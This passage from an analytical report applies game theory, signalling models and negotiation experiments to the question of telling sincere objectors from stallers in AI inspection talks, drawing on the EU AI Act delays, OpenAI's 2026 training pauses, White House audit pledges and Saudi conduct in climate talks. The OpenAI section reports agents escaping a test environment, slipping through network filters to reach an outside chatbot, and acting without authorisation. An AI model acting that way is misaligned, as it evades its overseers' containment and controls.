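### Dates that make waiting pay

Delay is most valuable when something outside the talks is about to change. An election may replace a demanding opponent with a less demanding one, as in the modified version of Fearon's $100 example. But an election can also make delay less attractive. Fearon counts elections and unstable governments among the reasons leaders give less weight to distant benefits, so a minister who expects to lose office may want to sign quickly. The analyst needs to know who is likely to take over and what that person would offer.

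A negotiator's mandate may also be about to expire. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1967, Congress had authorized American negotiators to make a deal only until a fixed date. According to Fearon, deadlines that trade negotiators set themselves have mostly failed to bring out final offers, but here the key concessions came just before the American authority ran out. The US administration had not asked for an extension, which helped convince the other parties that the deadline was real.

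The Uruguay Round, two rounds of trade talks later, went differently. American authority lapsed in December 1990, just after talks on agriculture had failed. The administration won an extension to June 1993, but that date also passed without agreement. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline may have been less credible because the law already provided for an extension. A party that expects its opponents to get more time has little reason to make its best offer before the deadline.

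Product launches matter most when a rule exempts products already on sale. The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

There were good reasons for a postponement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

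Delay could exempt some companies' systems from the rules, as well as giving companies more time to prepare. Before the vote, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems launched before the new dates would not have to comply unless their makers significantly modified them. Systems meant for public authorities would still come under the rules at the end of 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system launched before the new dates might stay exempt indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, because they carry the most duties. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the final text by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the exemption covers systems launched before the new dates.

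An exemption of this kind would change the firm's calculation. Suppose the firm launches its product during the year it gains by stalling, and the product is then permanently exempt from the rule. The firm earns 9 in the first year and 10 in each of the next four, or 49 in total, compared with 40 if it accepts the rule at once. The threat of a harsher rule would not deter it unless that rule also covered existing products. A developer that has to redesign its system every few months would benefit less, since a significant change would end the exemption.

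Postponing a rule addresses some objections much better than others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticizes legislators for only postponing them. A company that shares her objection gets temporary relief but later faces largely the same duties, whereas a company that was waiting for technical standards may get what it asked for if the standards arrive. An analyst should therefore ask whether time alone would solve the stated problem. If it would not, a party that asks only for time may have another reason for wanting it.

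Who benefits from slow talks also depends on what happens if they fail. The AI Act was already law, so without a deal to postpone them, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The postponement entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies that wanted the delay needed quick negotiations, and a legislator who opposed it could have gained by dragging them out. In the inspection example, there is no rule if talks fail, so slow talks help the rule's opponents.

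The analyst can compare the requested delay with the time needed for testing and the dates of relevant events. If the delegation's engineers need four months to test a guarded reading room, and its national developer will release a model in eleven months, the request for a full year needs explaining. The timing could still be a coincidence, because elections and product launches are so frequent that almost any delay would run past one.

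### Why fast progress makes a short delay valuable

If a car model sells for ten years, a one-year delay to a safety rule covers a tenth of that time. If an AI developer replaces its leading model every year, the same delay covers one model's entire commercial life. In the inspection example, the developer could train, sell and retire a model before any inspector arrived.

Fast progress also gives sincere parties a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully, run a pilot or hold off. If the company expects better AI soon, adopting AI becomes more attractive in general, but committing to today's version may become less attractive than waiting. This is most likely when the installed system would be hard to upgrade. A company that would learn a lot by using AI in production may still do better to start now.

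Governments face a similar choice when they write an inspection method into a treaty. If sensors on AI chips are improving quickly, a government might reasonably prefer waiting a year to committing to a decade of intrusive visits. The case for waiting is much weaker if governments can later replace the method without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

How much the public loses while governments study a problem depends on what developers do in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by scaling up a technology from learning as time passes. Scaling up may make a dangerous technology impossible to reverse, while waiting postpones its benefits. The paper recommends limiting how fast a developer may scale up. The delegation's request would delay only the rule, so developers could train larger models during the year of study. A temporary limit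 on scaling up would preserve the time for study and remove much of the commercial gain from delay.

Fast progress should make bargaining shorter in one respect. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the benefits of an agreement will not last long, because better terms are then worth less. If new technology will make an inspection rule obsolete in three years, a delegation gains little by spending one of those years arguing for two visits a year instead of five. A party that keeps delaying a short-lived rule is therefore more likely to want the delay itself rather than better terms. The exception is a rule that sets a precedent, since its terms could matter long after the rule has gone.

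### What an estimate of interests leaves open

A party that gains from delay can profit by stalling, but that does not establish that it intends to. If the delegation's country has a model due for release, the country benefits from a year without inspectors whether or not its engineers fear a leak. Other parties obstruct without any commercial motive, and an analyst who looks only at revenue will miss them. Fearon judges that American military objections to monitoring under SALT I, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1972, were often an acceptable cover for disliking the terms.

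The payoffs are also guesses, even when official figures exist. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission estimated that its package of digital reforms, including the AI Act changes, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. A foreign ministry's interest in keeping its training records secret is much harder to estimate in money.

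Small errors can reverse the result. If stalling costs the firm in the example 2 a year instead of 1, it earns 40 whether it stalls or accepts. If the harsher rule would be worth 6 a year instead of 4, the break-even risk doubles to one in eight. The firm will also act on its own estimates, which may be wrong. With the original figures, an analyst who puts the risk of a harsher rule at 10 per cent would expect the firm to accept, but a firm that puts the risk at 1 per cent will stall.

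An analyst who fills the gaps by inferring a party's preferences from its behaviour is reasoning in a circle. The analyst decides that a government is in Deadlock because it will not agree, then explains its refusal by the Deadlock. Fearon complains that scholars who try to fit real disputes to simple games spend most of their effort arguing about what the parties prefer. An analyst can reduce this risk by writing down a range for each payoff before looking at how the party negotiates, then repeating the calculation with the high and low figures. If the party gains from stalling across the whole range, it probably does have an incentive to delay. If it gains only when the downsides of stalling are close to their lowest plausible value, the analyst has not established that it benefits from delay.

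## What words and costly actions can reveal

An objector's interest in delay affects how much others should believe its claims. The governments in the inspection example can check some of the delegation's claims but must take its word for the rest. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it.

When lying carries no penalty, statements about motives reveal almost nothing. In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, an employer asks job applicants whether they are good workers, and all of them say yes. Every delegation will likewise say it would sign a safer rule, whether or not it would. Statements about the size of a danger can be more useful even then, because a delegation that wants extra precautions still usually wants more of them against a serious leak than a trivial one.

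### How much a biased party can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision. In the textbook version, applied here to the leak, the hazard *h* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Only the delegation knows *h*. The other governments decide what fraction *y* of the requested year to grant. They want *y* to equal *h*, and they lose (*y* − *h*)² if it doesn't. The delegation wants a longer delay, *h* + *b*, and loses (*y* − *h* − *b*)². Both sides know the bias, *b*.

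The governments cannot simply take the delegation at its word. If they did, it would report *h* + *b* instead of *h* and get exactly the delay it wanted. A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the delegation says only whether the hazard is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *c*. Governments that hear "low" know that the hazard is between 0 and *c*, so they grant the average, *c*/2. If they hear "high", they grant (1 + *c*)/2. When the hazard is exactly *c*, the delegation must be indifferent between the two messages, so the delay it wants has to lie halfway between the two responses:

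*c* + *b* = ½[*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line between "low" and "high" is 0.3. The others respond to "low" with a delay of 0.15 of a year, or about eight weeks, and to "high" with 0.65, or nearly eight months. If the hazard is 0.2, the delegation wants a delay of 0.3 of a year. Eight weeks is closer to that than eight months, so the delegation truthfully says "low".

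The dividing line reaches zero when *b* is 1/4. At that bias or above, the delegation can convey nothing, so the governments do best to grant half a year whatever it says.

A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), *N* grades of hazard are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Three grades therefore require a bias below 1/12, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. Each grade is 4*b* wider than the one below it. With seven grades at a bias of 0.01, the lowest covers hazards up to about 0.02 and the highest covers those from 0.74 to 1.

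A party biased towards caution gives more precise information when it plays down a danger than when it raises the alarm. If a delegation with this bias concedes that inspectors could safely see its training schedule, other governments can rely on that concession more than on its warnings about everything else.

At a bias of 0.1, even a two-word vocabulary of "low" and "high" cuts the governments' expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The delegation's expected loss is always *b*² more than theirs, so it falls by the same amount. It would fall further, from 0.041 to 0.01, if the delegation could commit to telling the exact truth before it learned the hazard. A principled objector is worse off because others cannot fully trust it, which gives it a reason to give something up to gain credibility.

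The model assumes that the governments know the delegation's bias, but in practice they have to estimate it from what the delegation stands to gain. The model also assumes that the delegation wants more delay when the hazard is greater. If an obstructor wants the full year regardless of the hazard, its warnings carry no information.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which human senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receiver's, but still more than the theory predicts. The researchers also tested eight language models as senders. The models typically reported the true value plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. None of these experiments involved diplomats, who have instructions from their capitals and practice at concealing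 things. But an analyst who ignores everything a biased party says will probably miss usable information.

### When an action separates the sincere from the insincere

An objector that cannot prove its good faith in words may be able to prove it by giving something up. For this to work, a sincere objector must lose less than it gains from being believed, and an insincere one must lose more than it would gain.

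Suppose being believed is worth 5 to either kind of delegation. An independent audit of the leak costs a truthful delegation 2 and a false one 9. The truthful delegation orders the audit and comes out 3 ahead, while the false one declines because it would lose 4, so the other governments can tell them apart. An advertising campaign about the dangers of inspection costs either delegation 3, so both would run one and the other governments would learn nothing from it. If the campaign cost 6, neither would run it, and the other governments would still learn nothing.

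A false delegation stands to lose more from the audit than an honest one because the auditor may expose it. Suppose both pay a fee of 2, and a false delegation would lose a further 10 in reputation and bargaining strength if exposed. If the auditor has a 70 per cent chance of discovering that there is no leak, the false delegation's expected loss is 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4, and the false delegation would order the audit too. It would break even at 30 per cent, where its expected loss of 5 equals what it gains from ordering the audit. What the auditor can see and publish therefore matters much more than the size of the fee.

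Truthful delegations may also refuse an audit, since it could leak the training records. If that risk raises the cost above 5, neither kind of delegation will agree to an audit, so a refusal does not show which kind a delegation is.

The calculation becomes harder when being believed is worth more to one kind of objector than to the other. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains the usual case, in which a party that cares less about an issue will not pay as much to be taken seriously. With safety objections, the obstructor may be willing to pay more. A principled delegation that convinces the others gets a safer inspection scheme, which might be worth 5 to it. An obstructor with a model due for release gets a year without inspectors, which might be worth 10, so it would pay 9 for the audit that was supposed to deter it. Before treating an objector's spending as evidence of sincerity,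 an analyst should ask what the delay is worth to it.

### Four ways to pay

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends resources upfront that it cannot recover, such as by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it ensures that backing down later would hurt it, usually by making a public promise that voters or allies would punish it for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

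The delegation would sink a cost by paying its own engineers to build a guarded reading room for inspectors. It would tie its hands if its foreign minister promised parliament to sign the rule once independest experts had approved the room. Fearon found that governments do better on average by tying their hands, because a sincere government loses nothing by making a promise it keeps. But tying hands reduces flexibility, and the minister may have to sign even after engineers discover a second leak.

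*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, applies a four-part version of this scheme to AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) trace the four-part version to the political scientist Kai Quek. They sort the four kinds of signal by when the sender incurs the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does later.

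| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some of the money | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

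The brief defines a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something if it fails to keep its word. This definition is useful, but the prospect of a loss isn't enough to distinguish sincere senders from insincere ones, as the advertising campaign shows. If every developer has to pay for a licence, an analyst learns little from one developer's payment. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an official may mistake an ordinary business decision for generosity.

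Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are pessimistic about sunk and installment costs. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one if its rivals relax, so it will willingly accept the same costs and wait. Costs that depend on later conduct are more promising, such as money in escrow that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. The delegation could make a similar deposit and recover it on signing a rule that prevents the leak. A sincere government would lose little more than the interest, though someone would have to decide whether the rule actually prevented the leak.

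They also identify two ways a good signal can stop working. If powerful AI makes a state or company much richer, a penalty that looks severe today may later be trivial. Intentions can also change if a company replaces its chief executive, or a government replaces its ministers, after others have accepted the signal.

### Whether observers believe costly signals

Theory assumes that observers draw the right conclusion from a costly action. Quek (2016) tested this in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* and reported that people in the sender's role sank costs to show resolve, but those in the receiver's role responded less than the theory predicts. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), he tested all four kinds of cost and found that each could make a sender more credible if the cost was high compared with what the sender had at stake.

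Most experiments on tying hands have tested whether audiences punish leaders for breaking their word. In a survey experiment by Tomz (2007), Americans judged a president who made a threat and backed down more harshly than one who had stayed out of the crisis. Such results matter because a promise can bind leaders only if breaking it would hurt them. They do not show that a foreign government would notice the domestic risk or believe the leader because of it.

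In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) find less support in this literature for the idea that audience costs are usually large enough to bind a leader. If these costs are too small, an irresolute state can bluff and then back down. Reassurance may be somewhat easier. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) in which audience costs helped make assurances credible, and a finding by Cebul and colleagues (2021) that a reputation for restraint does the same.

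These experiments mostly concern military threats, and survey respondents, unlike ministers, have no intelligence services to consult. Even so, observers will probably undervalue some sincere gestures, particularly if they were hostile to the sender from the start. The delegation might pay for the reading room and mean everything it says, yet fail to convince any other government. Their disbelief would be poor evidence that the gesture was insincere.

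### Promising in advance how to signal

A costly action can even mean the opposite of what it seems to. Sawada and colleagues study a state that wants to deter an attack. It may turn out to be resolved, meaning willing to fight for what it holds, or unresolved. Ordinarily it learns which it is before choosing how much to spend on exercises or troop movements. A resolved state has to spend enough that an unresolved one would not find it worthwhile to match the spending.

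The paper instead assumes that the state commits to a public rule before it knows how resolved it will be. The rule fixes which action the state will take in each case. If the rule is binding, an unresolved state cannot copy a resolved one, so the actions only have to look different, and the cheapest visible one is enough. To save money, the state assigns the costlier action to the less likely case.

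Suppose the state has an 80 per cent chance of being resolved, and the least costly visible action has a cost of 0.1. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the resolved state takes the action and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if the unresolved state does. Under the rule, a resolved state therefore does nothing, and anyone who sees the costly action learns that the state will not fight. The usual reading, that a costly action signals resolve, holds when resolve is less likely than not and reverses when it is more likely.

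The result depends on a commitment that the state cannot quietly abandon. Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws or automated systems to secure it. If the state can ignore its own rule, then, as in the ordinary case, only an action too burdensome for an obstructing state to copy is convincing.

AI developers' safety frameworks can change the meaning of an action in a similar way. A developer may announce, before it trains a model, that it will slow down if the model proves dangerous. If the announcement is binding, a slowdown is evidence that the model is dangerous, and a developer that carries on presumably has a safer one. Without such a commitment, a developer that carries on may be careless. So before treating a pause as proof of good character, an analyst should check whether the developer had already promised to pause.

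### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI had made such a promise in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

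The framework leaves OpenAI some discretion, because the company tests its own models and its leaders can reject the recommendations of its safety advisory group. The easiest course for an insincere firm would have been to conclude that Astra was below the threshold, so OpenAI's refusal to do so is some evidence of good faith. That evidence is weakened because a warning about a model's hacking skills also advertises how capable the model is.

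The August measures took time and computing power. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. The company mentioned "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure for them.

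Even an insincere firm would have done some of this, because any developer whose agent has escaped has to secure its systems or risk lawsuits and lost customers. Keeping the largest run on hold is harder to explain if the firm was insincere, because a firm that cared only about appearances could have publicised the repairs and started the run.

On 20 September another agent found a gap in the network filters and reached an outside chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its latest models for the second time in three months. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds that ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running, and that OpenAI would not restart the training run in which the escape happened. The company therefore lost research time and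 the work already done in that run, but no current sales.

The September pause may also have cost less than it seemed. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If the company could move chips from training to paying customers, pausing then was relatively cheap and may even have earned money. But the shortage came after the August pause, and it does not explain why OpenAI abandoned a training run for good.

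On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A reputation for caution was unusually valuable then, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those calling for the industry to slow down. But the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story before OpenAI announced it, which makes a staged gesture less likely, though companies sometimes leak news on purpose.

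The CSET brief treats a similar delay as a costly signal. Anthropic, a rival developer, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product, giving up the chance to be first. OpenAI gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was an update to a model already on sale and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a firm with no interest in public safety might have held it back too.

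Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not gone on sale, but not whether training had stopped. Even the news that it had resumed, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), came from a company statement on 23 October. Employees or journalists might have exposed a false claim, which gave these statements some credibility. An outside inspector with access to the data centres would have made them far more convincing.

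Together, the pauses are moderate evidence that OpenAI will accept delay when its safeguards fall short, but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to a law. If the company objected to a proposed rule on safety grounds, its record would support the claim that it takes the danger seriously, but not that it would accept a better rule. A firm that wants no rule has an additional reason to pause, since it can then argue that companies restrain themselves without one.

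OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the delay, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI later opposes a law that requires such documents, critics can quote the paper back at it. OpenAI could reply that it described its guidelines as initial and a full safety case (a complete, evidence-based argument about risk) as something to aspire to.

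### The White House audit pledges

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House set deadlines for it. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

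An analyst can learn little from the signatures. All six companies made the same promise, and any of them would have found it hard to refuse the president in public. An auditor's fee is negligible for firms of this size, and a reputation for responsible conduct could help them avoid stricter laws, so even a company that intended to change nothing had good reason to sign.

The dates make the pledge more informative because they commit the companies a little more firmly. A company can put off acting on a general promise to improve safety for years, but in January anyone can ask these companies to name their auditors. A company without one will have broken its word, and that will be hard to hide. It will still face only embarrassment unless the government, customers or investors impose a further penalty.

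Hiring an auditor distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only if the auditor is likely to expose a false claim. Suppose a company chooses which documents its auditor sees, and the auditor reports only to the company's board. The chance of public exposure might then be one in ten. With the figures from the delegation's audit, the expected cost to an insincere company is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. It gains 5 if others believe it, so it hires the auditor. The deadlines make this harder because companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due.

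Differences between the six companies will reveal more than their shared pledge. If one of them lets its auditor inspect training logs and publish the findings before any law requires this, it takes a risk that a company with something to hide would avoid.

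## Reading conduct during negotiations

Talks on the inspection rule could go on for months, giving the other governments much more conduct to observe than a single act such as an audit or a deposit. Those governments can see how the delegation answers proposals, who its members are and what it does when a deal is close. They may also be tempted to judge the delegates by their faces and voices, which are much less reliable.

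### Why demeanour is a poor guide

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, in real time and without training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies.

Judges with this record would correctly identify 47 of every 100 lies, but would also call 39 of every 100 true statements lies. If half of all statements are lies, about 55 per cent of their accusations are correct. If only one statement in ten is a lie, the figure falls to about 12 per cent. Laboratory studies almost always use an even split, as *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) points out, but nobody knows what proportion of diplomats' statements are lies.

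People around the world expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. Honest speakers may do the same when the stakes are high, and Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who badly want to be believed tend to look deceptive. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and seeming to lie, so a junior official who loses her place in the draft may come across as dishonest. Psychologists have examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no connection with it and the rest had only a weak one.

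Diplomats have some advantages over the judges in these studies because they often know one another and can compare today's speech with last year's. But a delegate's manner reveals at most what the delegate believes. If a government that wants to stall has told its engineers only to list every risk they can find, the engineers will present their list sincerely.

### An experiment on stalling

Glozman and colleagues based an experiment on their story of a company waiting for a regulator to leave office. They put 38 students of law, business and cognitive science into 19 pairs. In each pair, one student played a high-tech company and the other a government ministry. The company wanted a $400 million grant to expand its factory and the freedom to hire workers from anywhere. The ministry wanted to pay less and have the company hire locally. The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute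 sessions over a week, and partners could also write to each other between sessions.

In ten pairs, a deal was worth 200 points to each side, plus or minus an adjustment for its terms, and an impasse was worth nothing, so the company had an incentive to agree. The researchers told the other nine company negotiators that the official was about to retire and that a successor would offer better terms, and they set the points so that the company did better without a deal. These negotiators still couldn't simply refuse to talk, because the ministry could walk out and sign with a competitor. That left the company with nothing and earned the ministry 60 points at the start, falling by one point a minute. The researchers did not tell any of the students to stall.

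Nine of the ten sincere negotiators reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine false ones. Their conduct also differed on the way.

| Conduct of the company negotiator | Sincere | False |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 20 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Average time to reply in the last session | 16 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average time before the first concrete offer | 17 minutes | 27 minutes |
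| Made that offer without a request | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Average number of messages about the actual terms | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of outside constraints mentioned | 0.4 | 3 |
| Average grant demanded towards the end | $231 million | $333 million |
| Used a representative who could not sign | 0 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Average number of statements in favour of cooperating | 2.2 | 5.4 |

Both groups began with similar demands for the grant, and the gap appeared only towards the end. By then the ministry had less to gain from walking out, so a tough demand was safer. The false negotiators did not take a harder line on hiring, which was worth fewer points. Glozman and colleagues suggest that one extreme demand was enough to prevent a deal without making the company look unreasonable.

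False negotiators invented many of their constraints. They blamed shareholders, investors and superiors, none of whom appeared in their instructions. Several who used a representative without authority told the ministry they had no choice, although the decision was theirs.

The insincere negotiators also talked more about cooperation than the sincere ones did. When the ministry asked for extra exchanges by email, they always agreed. They refused every request for an extra live chat, though there were only about three of these. Email probably suited them better because they could take their time answering.

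The researchers expected false negotiators to cancel the second session more often, since that would leave less time to reach a deal, but only one in each group did. Cancelling may have seemed too hostile when the ministry could still walk out. A party that wants talks to continue without progress has good reason to avoid the most conspicuous obstruction.

The ministry negotiators mostly failed to notice when they faced a false negotiator. Asked on a five-point scale whether their partner wanted no agreement at all, those who had faced one gave an average of 2.2, and the others gave 2.0. They rated how much their partner had stalled at 3.4 and 3.0, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only two of the nine ministries facing a false negotiator walked out. Five others ended in an impasse, which earned them less than walking out would have. One ministry negotiator dominated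 the conversation so much that she missed how little her partner was contributing.

They did rate false negotiators worse on all 14 scales for qualities such as flexibility and professionalism, which may be a faint sign of intuition. But none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers combined the ratings into three broader measures, and sincere negotiators who bargain hard also annoy people.

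Some of the behavioural results are also fragile, because the study had only 19 pairs. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the stricter two-sided test, the results for overall reply time, the timing of the first offer and the final grant demand would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold, while those for messages about terms, invented constraints, representatives and cooperative talk would still meet it.

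Even a reliable difference between averages may be little help in judging an individual. The sincere negotiators sent an average of 16.6 messages about terms, with a standard deviation of 8.6, so one who was a standard deviation below average sent about eight, the same as the typical false negotiator. Glozman and colleagues therefore recommend looking for an accumulation of signs instead of relying on any one.

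The experiment also included no principled objectors, who are the hardest people to tell apart from obstructors. Its sincere negotiators had no safety objection to investigate and no minister to consult, and almost any deal suited them. A principled objector would probably have been slower and less forthcoming than they were.

Failure to agree is also weak evidence of insincerity. In *Insincere Negotiations*, Kang assigned some buyers in a laboratory negotiation to pursue goals other than a deal, such as playing for time or gathering information. She also varied whether the sellers were suspicious. With unsuspicious sellers, 61.1 per cent of negotiations ended in agreement when the buyer was sincere and 15.6 per cent when the buyer was insincere. With suspicious sellers, the figures were 56.3 and 9.1 per cent. Suspicion made no significant difference, and about four in ten negotiations with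 sincere buyers failed.

Kang also counted stalling tactics. Insincere buyers asked 63 irrelevant questions, compared with 15 from sincere buyers, and deflected the conversation 11 times, compared with 3. Each group rambled 51 times, so rambling may be a poor sign of bad faith.

A later review, *Insincere negotiations* (Kang, 2022), also covers people who sign an agreement they never intend to honour. They have no reason to stall, so a government that expects to deceive the inspectors might send the most agreeable delegation at the conference.

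### Saudi Arabia in the climate talks

The students negotiated for about an hour. UN climate talks have gone on for more than thirty years, and an independent reporting service, the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, covers the open meetings. Observers can therefore compare a delegation's behaviour across many subjects and sessions.

The political scientist Joanna Depledge had worked for both the bulletin and the UN climate secretariat before she studied Saudi Arabia's conduct. In *Striving for No* (Depledge, 2008), she concluded that the country was an obstructionist. She defined systematic obstruction as sustained, aggressive and aimed at the general direction of the talks, not only at one or two issues, so a government that fights hard over a single clause does not qualify.

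Saudi Arabia has an obvious motive to delay climate negotiations. Oil and gas provide half its national product and 70 per cent of its export income, and energy ministry officials have always dominated its delegation. These facts show only a motive, so the case that it obstructed the talks depends on what its delegates did. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*, a later review by Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts (2023), contains much of the evidence.

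*Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes procedural obstruction, which slows or derails the talks, from substantive obstruction, which includes keeping a subject out of the talks or shaping how others define it. During negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed any long-term goal that contained the word "carbon", including "decarbonization" and "carbon neutrality". The two kinds often overlap, since a procedural objection can keep a subject off the agenda.

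The UN climate talks make procedural obstruction easy. In the early 1990s Saudi Arabia and its allies refused to accept majority voting, so governments still take almost all substantive decisions by consensus. In 1996 a frustrated chair asked for a show of hands on a paragraph that treated the latest UN scientific assessment as a basis for urgent action. More than 100 countries supported the paragraph and 11, mostly oil exporters, opposed it, but the decision left it out.

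A delegate can also raise a point of order, a claim that the meeting is breaking its own rules. Chairs can hardly refuse a party the floor and must take its objection seriously. According to Depledge and colleagues, Saudi delegates have objected to late meetings, simultaneous meetings, missing translations and the status of documents. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, the Saudi delegates argued that the main political decision could not be discussed because it was not on the agenda.

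Saudi negotiators have been just as active in adding items to the agenda. They want the talks to address "response measures", the UN term for the economic effects of climate policy on countries such as oil exporters. They raise the subject under as many headings as possible, and it has become the fourth most discussed substantive issue in the talks, ahead of adaptation and science.

Saudi Arabia linked response measures to adaptation, which most countries understand as protecting people from extreme weather and rising seas. It insisted on "parallel progress", so that talks on adaptation could advance only if talks on response measures did too. Donor governments did not want to compensate oil exporters for lost revenue. Neither set of talks advanced much, and poor countries waited longer for help.

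Each of these tactics has legitimate uses, but the timing of the Saudi objections is harder to explain. Depledge and colleagues report that the delegation tends to stay quiet when other disputes, such as those between the United States and China, are already holding up the talks. If the delegation cared about translations and meeting times, it would presumably complain then too.

Observers of the talks say Saudi delegates have also blocked whole texts without giving a reason. In 1995, when governments were arguing over whether scientists could already detect human influence on the climate, Saudi Arabia missed some of the small meetings called to settle the matter, then opposed the wording in the full session. Like the students who refused live chats, it avoided the setting where others could press it for an answer. A small delegation might miss such meetings because it had nobody to send,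 but Depledge and colleagues describe the Saudi teams as highly skilled and well organised.

Its demands have changed while its resistance has continued. In the 1990s it asked for compensation, in the mid-2000s for help diversifying its economy, and more recently for support for carbon capture. This looks like a search for new reasons to resist. But technology and the wider debate also changed, and a government may reasonably update its requests.

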